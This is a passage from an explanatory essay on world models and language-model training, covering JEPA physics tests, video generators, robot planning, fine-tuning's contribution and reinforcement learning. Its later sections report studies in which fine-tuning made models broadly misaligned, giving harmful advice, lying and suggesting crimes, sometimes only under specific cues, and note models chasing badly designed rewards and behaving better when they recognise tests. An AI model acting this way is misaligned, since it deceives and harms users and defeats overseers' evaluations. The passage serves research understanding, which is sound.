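Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) propose a simpler remedy in *Rethinking JEPA*. They train a target encoder to predict pixels, freeze it, and then train a new encoder to predict its vectors. These vectors vary from video to video, so the new encoder can't match them by always giving the same output. The new encoders outperform V-JEPA 2's on a range of tests, and even a small, mediocre target encoder was good enough. Pixel prediction can supply the representations that latent prediction needs, and the choice between the two matters less than people debating them suggest.

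### Surprise at impossible events

Developmental psychologists show infants two similar scenes, one of which is physically impossible, such as a ball rolling behind a screen and never coming out, and measure which one they look at for longer. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) gave V-JEPA a similar test in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*. The model received the start of a video and predicted the representation of what followed. Its "surprise" was the distance between that prediction and the representation of the real frames. In each pair of videos, the one with the higher surprise counted as the model's answer to which was impossible, so guessing would score 50%.

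V-JEPA scored 98% on the IntPhys test, 66% on GRASP and 62% on InfLevel. Untrained networks scored close to 50% on IntPhys. A pixel predictor, VideoMAEv2, and two language models that accept video, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Qwen2-VL, did only slightly better than untrained networks across the three tests. The researchers had to ask the language models in words which video was impossible, so their scores aren't strictly comparable with the others, and both models are now old.

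V-JEPA did well on whether objects continue to exist when hidden and whether they keep their shape, but it did no better than untrained networks on collisions or on whether solid objects can pass through each other. A version trained on only 128 hours of different videos still scored above 70% on every property in IntPhys. The researchers take this as evidence that a learner doesn't need innate knowledge of objects. For each property and model, they chose the context length that gave the best score, which raises all the scores somewhat.

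A harder test, *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025), gave very different results. It uses realistic scenes with complex lighting, moving cameras and longer periods in which objects are out of sight.

| Model | What it predicts | IntPhys | IntPhys 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VideoMAEv2 | Pixels | 59% | 54% |
| Cosmos | Compressed pixels | 85% | 49% |
| V-JEPA | Learned representation | 98% | 54% |
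| V-JEPA 2 | Learned representation | 87% | 58% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Text | 56% | 56% |
| People | – | – | 96% |

V-JEPA may have failed because it can process only a few seconds of video at a time, rather than because it lacked a concept of a lasting object. But if the concept stops working when the camera moves, it is narrow. Cosmos's 85% on the older test also weakens the claim that learned representations are the key, because the compressed form Cosmos uses comes from a network trained only to reproduce images.

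Prediction error may not be a good measure of physical surprise. Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026), in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, simulated a ball falling towards either a solid platform or a hole. The ball stopped at platform level in half the videos and kept falling in the other half. V-JEPA 2's average error was higher when the ball stopped, with or without a platform beneath it. Measuring surprise by this error would correctly pick out a ball that hovers over a hole, but it would also rank a ball that lands on a platform as more surprising than one that falls through it.

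The same researchers trained linear probes on V-JEPA 2's activations to classify events from IntPhys 2 as possible or impossible. The probes were right 58% of the time, compared with 49% for probes on a pixel predictor. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026) used more complex probes that compare moments in time, and reports 78% for V-JEPA 2 and 76% for VideoMAE, another pixel predictor. All its scores are multiples of 1/51, which suggests that the test had 51 items and that these two scores differ by only one item. Latent prediction has at most a modest advantage here, and the result depends a good deal on the probe.

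### Video generators and physical law

Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, trained video generators from scratch on simulated videos of balls that move steadily, collide or fall. Each model generated the rest of a video from its first three frames, and a program measured the speed of the balls in the generated frames.

For steady motion, a model trained on 3 million videos had an average speed error of 0.012 on new videos within the range of sizes and speeds it had trained on. This is almost perfect, since measuring the speed in the original videos already gives an error of 0.010. Outside the training range, the error was 0.427, and neither more data nor a larger model reliably reduced it, whereas a model that had learned that a ball keeps its speed would have been accurate there too.

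The models appeared to copy the most similar training video. One model, trained on fast balls moving in both directions, sometimes reversed a slow ball that was moving to the right. Another had seen only red balls and blue squares. When given a blue ball, it turned the ball into a blue square straight after the supplied frames, and this kind of switch happened in all 1,400 test cases. When attributes conflicted, the models kept colour first, then size, then speed, and shape last.

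The video models were better at combining things they had seen separately. In scenes with several kinds of object, raising the number of training combinations from 6 to 60 reduced the share of physically implausible videos from 67% to 10% on new combinations. The number of videos also rose tenfold, so variety may not explain all of the improvement, but the results from Manhattan taxi routes suggested a similar benefit. The failure outside the training range also fits the theory, which gives no guarantees about unseen situations.

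Today's commercial generators were trained on far more video. *The Flip Test* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 video models on pairs of nearly identical images with opposite outcomes, such as a box resting just before or just past the point where it would tip off a table. The test doesn't depend on unusual speeds. A model passes a pair if it generates the correct outcome for both images, so random guessing would pass 25% of pairs. The best model, Gemini Omni Flash 1.1, averaged 18.3%, and no model passed more than 5.3% on simulated scenes. Scores can fall below chance because a model that always generates the same outcome for both images fails every pair.

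In a further test, the researchers moved the object in equal steps, only one of which changed what should happen. The video models changed their prediction about as often on the irrelevant steps as on the decisive one. Gemini 3.6 Flash, a language model that accepts images, changed its answer on 61% of the decisive steps and only 15% of the others, so the images contained the necessary information. V-JEPA's earlier advantage over such language models may have been due more to the models available at the time than to language itself.

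The best generator passed 73.7% of the pairs when the prompt included the outcome. It can usually generate the correct outcome when given it, but can't predict it. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) reports that whether a video obeys physical laws can be read from the internal states of video generators, even when their own output breaks those laws. This information doesn't govern the output, so it falls short of a concept.

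Luo and colleagues conclude that next-frame prediction doesn't force a model to extract the exact physical state. A difference of a few millimetres rarely changes what happens in an ordinary video, so this is another distinction that barely affects the average loss.

### What a child's camera teaches

SAYCam, a set of 472 hours of recordings from cameras worn by three children between 6 and 32 months old, is closer to what an infant sees than internet video is. In *Learning high-level visual representations from a child's perspective without strong inductive biases*, Orhan and Lake (2024) trained networks on about 200 hours of one child's recordings, without labels. The networks learned broad categories and could roughly locate objects in an image. On average, the best ones reached 70% of the performance of a strong model trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They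 were also less focused on objects than that model. Networks trained to fill in the hidden part of an object got its outline, colour and texture roughly right but did poorly on the details.

They seem to fall much further short in physics. In *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025) trained a V-JEPA model on SAYCam and tested it on IntPhys 2. It scored 50%, no better than guessing, whereas infants reliably show some knowledge of hidden and continuously moving objects before their first birthday. V-JEPA 2, trained on more than a million hours of video, scored only 52% in the same comparison. The child's footage was therefore not obviously worse training data, and the test may be too hard for models of this kind.

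The comparison with children is also unfair in some ways. 472 hours is less than six weeks of a child's waking experience, at 12 hours a day. A child also chooses where to look, picks things up and drops them. Su and colleagues suspect that a learner needs to connect its own movements with what it sees, and recommend recording motion or actions alongside the video.

### Planning towards a goal image

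Meta trained V-JEPA 2's encoder on over a million hours of video, mostly from YouTube. Much of this shows people doing things, so the video does contain some behaviour to copy. With a probe trained on labelled examples, the model can forecast what a cook will do one second later. Its best version had the right action among its top five guesses about 40% of the time, averaged over the types of action. But the model can't act after training on video alone, because a video of a hand doesn't record the commands that moved it. A small amount of action data can add this ability.

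Assran and colleagues then froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on under 62 hours of video of a robot arm, together with the arm's movements. The predictor learned to predict the encoder's representation of what the camera would show after a given movement. People had controlled the arm remotely, and some of their attempts had failed. The failures didn't matter because the predictor was learning the effects of movements, not which movements to choose.

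To make the robot do something, the researchers give it a picture of the desired result. Let *z* be the representation of the current camera image, *s* the arm's position and *z*_goal the representation of the picture. The program searches for the movements *a* that minimise

$$\big\|P(a; s, z) - z_{\text{goal}}\big\|_1$$

It samples 800 possible movements, predicts the result of each, samples again around the best ones, and repeats this for 10 rounds. The arm makes the chosen movement, the camera takes a new image and the search starts again. The procedure uses no reward.

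In two laboratories that didn't appear in the training data, the arm always reached the right location. It grasped a cup in 65% of attempts and a box in 25%, and it picked up the cup and put it in the right place in 80%. Octo, a model fine-tuned to imitate the operators' movements in the same collection of robot data, succeeded in 15%, 0% and 15% of attempts at these three tasks. Cosmos, a video generator, took four minutes to choose each movement, compared with 16 seconds for V-JEPA 2, and never completed the pick-and-place task. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey of world models, attributes V-JEPA 2's success to predicting representations and taking actions into account. *V-JEPA 2.1* (Mur-Labadia, Muckley and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that raised the success rate for grasping by 20 percentage points.

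The experiments were small, with 10 attempts per task in each laboratory. The researchers tried several camera positions by hand before choosing one that worked. For the pick-and-place task, they supplied three pictures in order, showing the object in the gripper, then near its destination and then in place, so they did part of the planning themselves. As the model predicts further ahead, its errors build up and the number of possible plans grows exponentially.

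Even so, knowledge and behaviour are more clearly separate in the robot than they can be in a language model. The robot learned how scenes change through prediction, and the picture specifies which change to bring about. In LeCun's list of ways to specify behaviour, this counts as giving the agent an objective. The objective comes from outside, though, and lasts for one task, so the same weights produce different behaviour with a different picture.

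## How much fine-tuning adds to what prediction taught

Meta's robot had learned how scenes change, but it did nothing useful until someone gave it a picture of a goal. A base language model also needs a prompt or further training before it reliably behaves like an assistant. If it already has most of an assistant's abilities, a short prompt or a little training should be enough. Researchers have tried to measure how little is needed, and they disagree about what the results imply about pretraining.

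### A thousand examples

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, fine-tuned a 65-billion-weight base model from Meta on only 1,000 prompts with answers. They took 750 of these from sites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow and wrote the other 250 themselves, keeping the style of the answers consistent. They used no rankings and no reinforcement learning.

People then compared LIMA's answers to 300 new prompts with answers from commercial systems. They judged LIMA's answer as good or better in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 58% with Google's Bard, and 65% with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained on human feedback. Zhou and colleagues concluded that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, while fine-tuning teaches it which style and format to use with people. They called this the superficial alignment hypothesis.

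Prompting alone can have much of the same effect as fine-tuning. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, put a short description of the assistant's role and three sample answers in front of each question. With this prompt, base models matched or beat some fine-tuned versions of themselves when GPT-4 judged the answers. The researchers also compared a fine-tuned Llama-2 model with its base version token by token. The fine-tuned model's token was also the base model's most likely token about 78% of the time, and most of the large differences were stylistic, such as greetings and disclaimers.

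These results concern answers that sound helpful, the quality judges could most easily see. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained weaker models on ChatGPT's answers. The models impressed human raters, but targeted tests of knowledge and problem-solving showed that they had closed little of the gap with ChatGPT. A test with objective answers is therefore a better way to find out what fine-tuning adds.

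### The shortest program that does the job

"Superficial" could mean that fine-tuning needs few examples, changes few weights, or does nothing that a prompt couldn't do. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replace all of these with one measure. Take a task *T*, such as school maths problems, and a target score δ. The complexity of the task, given a model with weights θ, is the length of the shortest program *P* that reaches the target with the model's help:

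$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_{P}\,\{\mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}$$

The model's weights and standard software libraries don't count towards the program's length, but the program has to contain everything else it uses, including any prompt, training examples or new weights. The hypothesis is then that many useful tasks need a long program without the pretrained model but only a short one with it.

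Nobody can compute the true minimum, so the researchers looked for short programs that work. Some contained a prompt, some contained training examples, and others contained a small set of extra weights. To shorten the prompts and examples, the researchers compressed the text using the model's own predictions. The compressed length in bits is roughly the model's total loss on the text, so a model that predicts the text better can compress it into fewer bits.

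The experiments tested three base models with 3 to 32 billion weights on GSM8K (a set of school maths problems), English-to-French translation and following precise instructions. Without adaptation, the models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the maths problems. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised the largest model's score to 72.2%. A program of 3,992 bits raised another model's translation score from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, a standard measure of overlap with human translations. The best scores on following instructions required programs of just over a megabyte.

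545 bytes is too little to teach a network arithmetic and English, so nearly all of the ability must have come from the pretrained weights. With the same methods, a network with random weights never got more than 1.1% of the maths problems right, compared with 67.6% for the pretrained version of that network.

But a short program doesn't always mean that the model already had the knowledge. The rules of chess and instructions for learning by self-play would also fit in a small file, and with enough computation they could turn random weights into a strong player. The measure includes only the program's length, not how long it runs. The definition partly addresses this by requiring that the task be complex without the model, but Vergara-Browne and colleagues could not estimate that complexity, so they measured only half of their hypothesis.

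Fine-tuning also played an important role in their results. The smallest base model, SmolLM3, needed a program of about 6.2 gigabytes to reach its best maths score, roughly the space needed to store all 3 billion of its weights at 16 bits each. After the developers' own fine-tuning, models reached about their best scores with programs of 10,000 bits. SmolLM3's best score also rose, from 58.4% to 82.8%. That fine-tuning included training problems from GSM8K, which may explain part of the change.

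### Where more examples keep helping

Fine-tuning seems to teach more than style. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) tested this in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, with models of several sizes from the Llama and Mistral families. A handful of examples was enough to teach the format of an answer. But scores in maths, programming and questions that require several facts kept rising as the researchers added examples, following a power law like the ones that describe pretraining. If fine-tuning taught only style, scores should have changed little after a few hundred examples. The fine-tuned models could also learn to use facts that were not in their pretraining data.

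Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that this depends on the target score. Their largest model reached 78.4% in maths with a program of 151 kilobytes, and much larger programs barely improved on that. On this reading, pretraining supplied most of what a modest score requires, so fine-tuning has little to add, but getting the remaining problems right may require far more new information.

New facts are also harder to add than new formats. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, fine-tuned a model on both questions it could already answer and questions it couldn't. It learned the unfamiliar answers much more slowly, and once it had learned them, it made more mistakes about facts it had learned before fine-tuning. The unfamiliar examples may have taught it to answer confidently even when it hadn't learned the answer.

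Another test of depth is which parts of the network need to change. Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) let fine-tuning adjust only the last step, which turns activations into token probabilities. This captured much of what safety training does but not what reasoning needs. Vergara-Browne and colleagues object that adjusting only the last step is an inefficient way to adapt a model, because other programs are both shorter and more accurate, so its failure on reasoning is weak evidence of how much new information reasoning takes.

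*A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) compared base models with versions fine-tuned on demonstrations. In a model with 32 billion weights, the activations in most layers were nearly the same before and after, with a similarity above 0.98 on a scale where 1 is identical. Similarity fell to about 0.94 in the last layer. But when the researchers trained only some of the layers on maths, the middle ones worked best, solving 37.5% of the problems compared with 28% when they spread the same kind of training over the whole network. Training only the last fifth of the layers did worse. Useful learning therefore doesn't necessarily happen in the layers that change most.

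### Rewards for answers a program can check

Demonstrations show a model someone else's answer. Since 2024, developers have relied increasingly on reinforcement learning with answers that a program can check, such as the result of a sum or whether code passes its tests. The training works like this:

1. The model makes several attempts at a problem, writing out its reasoning before each answer.
2. A program gives each attempt a reward *r* of 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't.
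3. Each attempt gets a score that compares its reward with the average for that problem. In one common version, this is $A_i = (r_i - \bar r)/\sigma_r$, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards.
4. The training program adjusts the weights to make the tokens in attempts with positive scores more likely, and those in attempts with negative scores less likely.

If two of eight attempts are right, those two score +1.73 each and the other six score −0.58 each. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. Nobody shows the model how to reason, but the reward can't strengthen anything until the model occasionally reaches the right answer by itself.

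According to OpenAI, GPT-4 could already benefit from reasoning step by step, which motivated the company to strengthen this ability deliberately and led to its reasoning models. Such training may only make existing reasoning more reliable, or it may also produce reasoning that the base model could never have found.

### More attempts or new abilities

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with versions trained further by reinforcement learning. The researchers counted how many of the same problems each model could solve at least once in *k* attempts, a measure called pass@*k*. The reinforcement-trained models were well ahead with one attempt, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them with dozens or hundreds.

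Suppose, for example, that a base model solves problem A in 50% of attempts and problem B in 1%. Training raises A to 99% but lowers B to zero, because the model now always tries the method that works for A. With one attempt per problem, the average success rate rises from 25.5% to 49.5%. With 256 attempts, the base model has a 92% chance of solving B at least once, while the trained model still never solves it.

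Yue and colleagues found this pattern on real problems. On the 30 problems of a 2024 American mathematics competition, one base model solved every problem that its trained version solved, plus four that the trained version never solved. The base model also gave high probability to most of the reasoning that the trained version wrote. By contrast, models trained on reasoning written by a stronger model could solve problems that they could not solve before.

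A model given many attempts can also reach the right answer by guessing. The answers in that competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. Yue and colleagues read a small sample of the base models' solutions to hard problems and found valid reasoning in most. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) had another language model check the reasoning and counted an attempt only if both the reasoning and the answer were correct. By this measure, the trained model stayed ahead of the base model on two years of the competition, however many attempts both had.

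Other researchers replied that the training had been too short or too narrow. In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) continued reinforcement learning for more than 2,000 steps on maths, code, science and logic puzzles, with safeguards to keep the model from narrowing too early to a few methods. On some puzzles, the starting model failed every attempt, while the trained model usually succeeded. The gains were largest where the starting model was weak, and small or absent in some areas of maths where it was already strong. However, the starting model had already been trained to imitate long reasoning from a stronger model, so the study measures gains over pretraining plus that imitation training, not over pretraining alone.

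Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) invented simple operations on strings of letters, so they knew exactly what was new to the model. They first taught it to perform each operation, then used reinforcement learning to train it on problems that combined two. The model could then solve problems that combined more than two, which it had never practised. Training on single operations, or on worked examples of the combinations, didn't have this effect. Whether reinforcement learning created a new ability depends on whether learning to combine known operations counts as one.

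At the scale of commercial systems, the latest evidence comes from Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer of Anthropic, compared pretraining loss with an overall capability score, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on the post, gives these figures for OpenAI's models:

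| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

GPT-4o and the reasoning models o1 and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 140, compared with 130 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with hardly any change in loss.

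Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* shows that the effect was visible across the industry. The best score on Epoch's capability index rose almost twice as fast from April 2024 as in the previous two years. This speed-up began roughly when reasoning models and reinforcement learning became important.

These scores show that later training adds a great deal to what users get, but they don't settle whether it creates new abilities, because a benchmark usually counts only one attempt at each question. GPT-4o might have found many of o3's answers if given ten thousand attempts, but users wouldn't have benefited without a way to recognise the right ones.

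### The coverage principle

Whether a reward can strengthen a good answer depends on how often the base model produces one. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) built a theory around this in *The Coverage Principle*. A base model has good coverage if it gives a reasonable probability to good answers across the range of questions. To measure this, they compare the model's probability for an answer, π̂, with the probability π under a source of good answers:

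$$\mathrm{Cov}_N = \Pr\!\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\hat\pi(y \mid x)} \ge N\right]$$

where *x* is a question and *y* is an answer drawn from the source. Cov_N is the share of good answers that the model makes at least *N* times too rare, so a low value is good. If it is low, taking somewhat more than *N* attempts and keeping the best one will usually work. If it is high, many questions will defeat that method, and a reward for correct answers will rarely have anything to strengthen.

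The average loss is related to coverage but can't replace it. Suppose each of 100 questions has one right answer. One model gives every right answer a probability of 1/1,024, for a loss of 10 bits per question. Another answers 90 questions correctly with certainty but gives the right answers to the other ten a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ each, so its loss also averages 10 bits. With 5,000 attempts per question, the first model would solve nearly all 100 questions, while the second would still solve only 90. The second model looks much better before any further training, but the first is the better starting point for reinforcement learning.

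Chen, Huang and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, training on next-token prediction tends to produce good coverage. The total divergence between a model and its source grows with the length of the answers, but coverage need not get worse in the same way, and it can become good with less data than one would expect from the loss. This helps explain why next-token prediction, which doesn't train for usefulness, produces such a good starting point for making models useful.

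The principle also explains why self-play can begin from random weights in chess but not in mathematics. A game between two random players sometimes ends in a win, which provides a result to learn from, but random text practically never contains a proof.

However, coverage limits only what a single round of training can strengthen, and a series of rounds can go further. If a proof has ten steps and the model gets each right 10% of the time, it completes one proof in ten billion attempts. Practice on problems of one or two steps might raise the success rate for each step to 90%, and the model would then complete about 35% of the full proofs. Proofs that the base model almost never completed become common, even though each round reinforced only answers the model could already sometimes produce. This reconciles much of the dispute, since short training on a fixed set of problems should mostly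 strengthen abilities the model already has, while long training on increasingly difficult problems can take it beyond them.

### Counting the contribution in bits

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, uses invented numbers to show how unequally prediction and fine-tuning might contribute to a model's abilities. His example tracks the probability that a model asked for a hard mathematical proof will succeed at different points in training.

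| Stage | Chance of success afterwards | Bits added |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 10⁻⁵⁰ | – |
| Pretraining | 0.1% | 156 |
| Training on human preferences | 1% | 3.3 |
| Reinforcement learning with rewards | 30% | 4.9 |

The last column is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between successive probabilities, so each bit represents a doubling of the probability. Pretraining supplies 156 of about 164 bits, or 95%. Byrnes uses the example in an argument about whether language models get their abilities from imitating people.

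Pretraining's share depends heavily on the first probability, which nobody has measured. A network that chose evenly among 50,000 tokens would write a particular text of just under 11 tokens with a probability of about 10⁻⁵⁰. For a text of 100 tokens, the probability would be 10⁻⁴⁷⁰, and pretraining's share would become 99.5% even though the trained models were the same. Counting the many forms a proof can take raises the probability, but there is no natural place to stop counting them.

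The number of bits gained is also a poor measure of usefulness. Raising the probability of success from 10⁻⁵⁰ to 10⁻⁴⁰ adds 33 bits, four times as much as both later stages together, but leaves the model useless. Raising it from 0.1% to 30% adds only 8.2 bits, but cuts the average number of attempts needed from 1,000 to about three. A mathematician with an automatic proof checker might manage with the earlier model, but a person who asks a medical question and can't check the answer needs the later one.

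The arithmetic is least informative about behaviour. If a model is equally likely to write a helpful or a harmful reply to some request, one bit is enough to determine which it writes. Pretraining might have taken hundreds of bits to make either reply coherent, but people care about the bit that decides between them. Byrnes's figures support the claim that ability comes mostly from prediction, but the 5% doesn't measure how much control fine-tuning has over a model.

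### Prediction is still improving

OpenAI's record of its own losses suggests that pretraining has kept improving. For some years it had seemed to be levelling off, which implied that most further progress would have to come from the later stages of training. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, welcomed this record as rare evidence from a closed laboratory.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for the evaluation group METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the loss figures for OpenAI's released models. Until February 2026, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year. After that it fell by 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast. At that rate, the loss fell by about 0.12 in nine months of 2026, more than it would have fallen in five years at the earlier rate.

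Such numbers seem small because they are averages per token. The loss fell by 0.144 per token, from 0.904 for GPT-4o to 0.76 for the model that began to produce important mathematics. If the units are natural logarithms, that makes a typical passage of 100 tokens about 1.8 million times as probable. The figures are for OpenAI's code, not for proofs, but a similar improvement could make answers that the model almost never produced common enough for reinforcement learning to reinforce. This would fit OpenAI's experience, since it had been giving its models open mathematical problems for more than a year, and the breakthroughs began only after the base model improved.

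The timing doesn't prove that the lower loss was the cause. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* notes that everything about these models tends to improve together. It also gives reasons to be careful with the curve, including the small amount of test data and a possible failure to correct for a change in how OpenAI splits text into tokens. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape may be an artefact of the measurement. Microsoft provided some outside support when it tested its MAI-2 base model on the same data and reported a loss of 0.819, close to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

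It is also unclear whether the fast rate will last. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then released the accumulated research in a single generation of models around March 2026, which would explain the steep line. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and spending on computing, and only in small part to AI doing the research. It expects new abilities to appear at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know which ones.

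Better data may matter more than better training methods. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using different combinations of the training methods and text collections published in each year from 2019 to 2025. Newer text cut the computing needed to reach a given test score by a factor of 12, while newer methods cut it by a factor of 3.7. The experiments used at most 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations, a tiny fraction of what large companies use, so the ratio may differ for leading models. But the result resembles the one for the Manhattan taxi routes, where the choice of routes mattered more than their number.

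Pachocki wants companies to agree on limits to pretraining loss and not cross them until they can monitor their models better. This would leave a gap, because Kaplan's figures indicate that a limit that stopped GPT-4.5 would have allowed the more capable o3. According to IT之家, Kaplan also warns that developers would respond by relying more on reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can directly encourage a model to chase its score. He reports that automated tests found less misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's larger recent models, with scores falling from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. But models have also become better at recognising tests, so the scores may have fallen partly because models behave better when observed.

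## How behaviour taught by fine-tuning generalises

A set of examples usually fits more than one rule. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites the case of an agent that earned a reward for collecting a coin in a video game, but learned to run to the right through the level instead of going for the coin.

Fine-tuning a language model raises the same problem on a larger scale, because the model has already learned many concepts that could account for the examples. After training on a thousand polite, accurate answers, it might have learned to answer those kinds of question that way, or it might have learned to act as a polite, accurate person would in any situation. The second possibility would help explain why LIMA needed only a thousand examples, but it would also mean that a few thousand bad examples could teach a model much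 more than the bad behaviour they contain.

### Insecure code

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python code, paired with answers containing security flaws that the user hadn't asked for and the assistant didn't mention. The resulting model also behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. "Misaligned" broadly means acting against what developers intend, and in these experiments it mostly means giving malicious or harmful answers.

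*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) summarises two control experiments. Models fine-tuned on secure code didn't become broadly misaligned, and neither did models fine-tuned on insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes, such as a computer security class. According to *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), models trained on the educational version still write insecure code about as often as models trained on insecure code the user hadn't requested. Learning to write flawed code therefore can't by itself explain the harmful answers, which also depended on whether the assistant was deceiving the user.

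The effect also occurs with training data other than code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. All of these models became more misaligned than the one trained on insecure code. When a user asked the car-maintenance model for ten ideas for making money quickly, its first three were robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

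The rate of harmful answers varies widely with the model, the data and the questions. Wang and colleagues cite a study in which a model with 14 billion weights gave misaligned answers 40% of the time, while 99% of its answers stayed coherent. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points to evidence that such rates shift substantially when a different judge scores the same answers, and that the usual tests don't separate misalignment from a general loss of ability. According to *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026), Minder and colleagues also object that training only on narrow data is unrealistic, since developers use a broad mixture. When Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect answers in the training data, broad misalignment appeared once 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad, so a small number of bad examples in a good dataset may do no visible harm.

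### A toxic character in the activations

To find out what had changed inside GPT-4o, Wang and colleagues split its activations into 2.1 million features, using a second network trained on text from GPT-4o's pretraining data. They compared each feature's average activity before and after the harmful fine-tuning and kept the 1,000 whose activity had increased most. They strengthened these features one at a time in the original model and weakened them in the misaligned ones. Ten features strongly influenced harmful answers both when strengthened and when weakened.

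The most influential of the ten features was most active on pretraining passages that quote morally questionable characters, so the researchers named it the "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o give harmful answers in the style of a comic villain, and weakening it suppressed such answers in the misaligned models. Several of the other nine responded to sarcasm or satirical bad advice. The toxic persona feature meets the tests of a concept unusually well because it is readable, affects the output, and works both in passages about other people and in the assistant's own answers.

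Wang and colleagues suggest that the model learned many characters in pretraining, some of them malicious. Making a malicious character more prominent raises the probability of the bad answers in the fine-tuning data, which lowers the loss. It also changes the model's answers on other subjects, such as robbing banks, because the character isn't specific to the fine-tuning data. In principle, the model could have learned only to write insecure code. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* cites a 2026 study by Soligo and colleagues, which found that models learn the broad change more easily.

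An experiment with reinforcement learning supports this. Thousands of bad answers written by a language model contain enough information that training on them could pass on a whole malicious style, whereas a reward is only a number. When Wang and colleagues trained the reasoning model o3-mini with a grader that rewarded incorrect answers, it still became broadly misaligned, and some versions referred to themselves in their reasoning as a "bad boy" or a similar character. If one number per answer is enough to bring out a malicious character, the model must already have had most of what it needed to play one. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) gives more direct evidence of when this develops. The directions it finds for character traits form early in pretraining, and directions taken from those early versions of the model still steer the fully fine-tuned model.

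### How easily the damage is undone

Wang and colleagues next tried to reverse the effect. They fine-tuned the insecure-code model on 120 examples of secure code, which reduced its rate of misaligned answers to 0.1%, or one ambiguous case. Fine-tuning it instead on 120 examples of correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, reduced the rate to 0.5%. After longer training, the model trained on health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one trained on secure code, so the model's general character may be easier to change than the specific habit.

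*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) gives a reason for caution. Its models also seemed to recover almost at once, but largely because the good and bad examples differed in length. When the researchers evened out the lengths, they could repeatedly make the models misaligned and then aligned again.

The recovery can also be less complete than it looks. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned models on insecure code and then on as many as 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. The models gave good answers to the standard test questions, but some misalignment returned when the researchers asked for the answer as a Python string, a format that resembles the insecure code. Mixing the two kinds of data had a similar result. With 20% insecure code in the mix, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time when asked for a Python string. Without that request, the rate stayed below 0.4% even with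 90% insecure code.

Cues unrelated to code can also trigger misalignment. The same researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. When a user complained of being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of the model's answers were misaligned, compared with none when the user was bored on a road trip. Even models trained on the educational control show some misalignment when the prompt mentions teaching or education. Fine-tuning had taught these models to be harmful in particular contexts, so a test without the right cue would miss the harmful behaviour.

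### Which character would say this?

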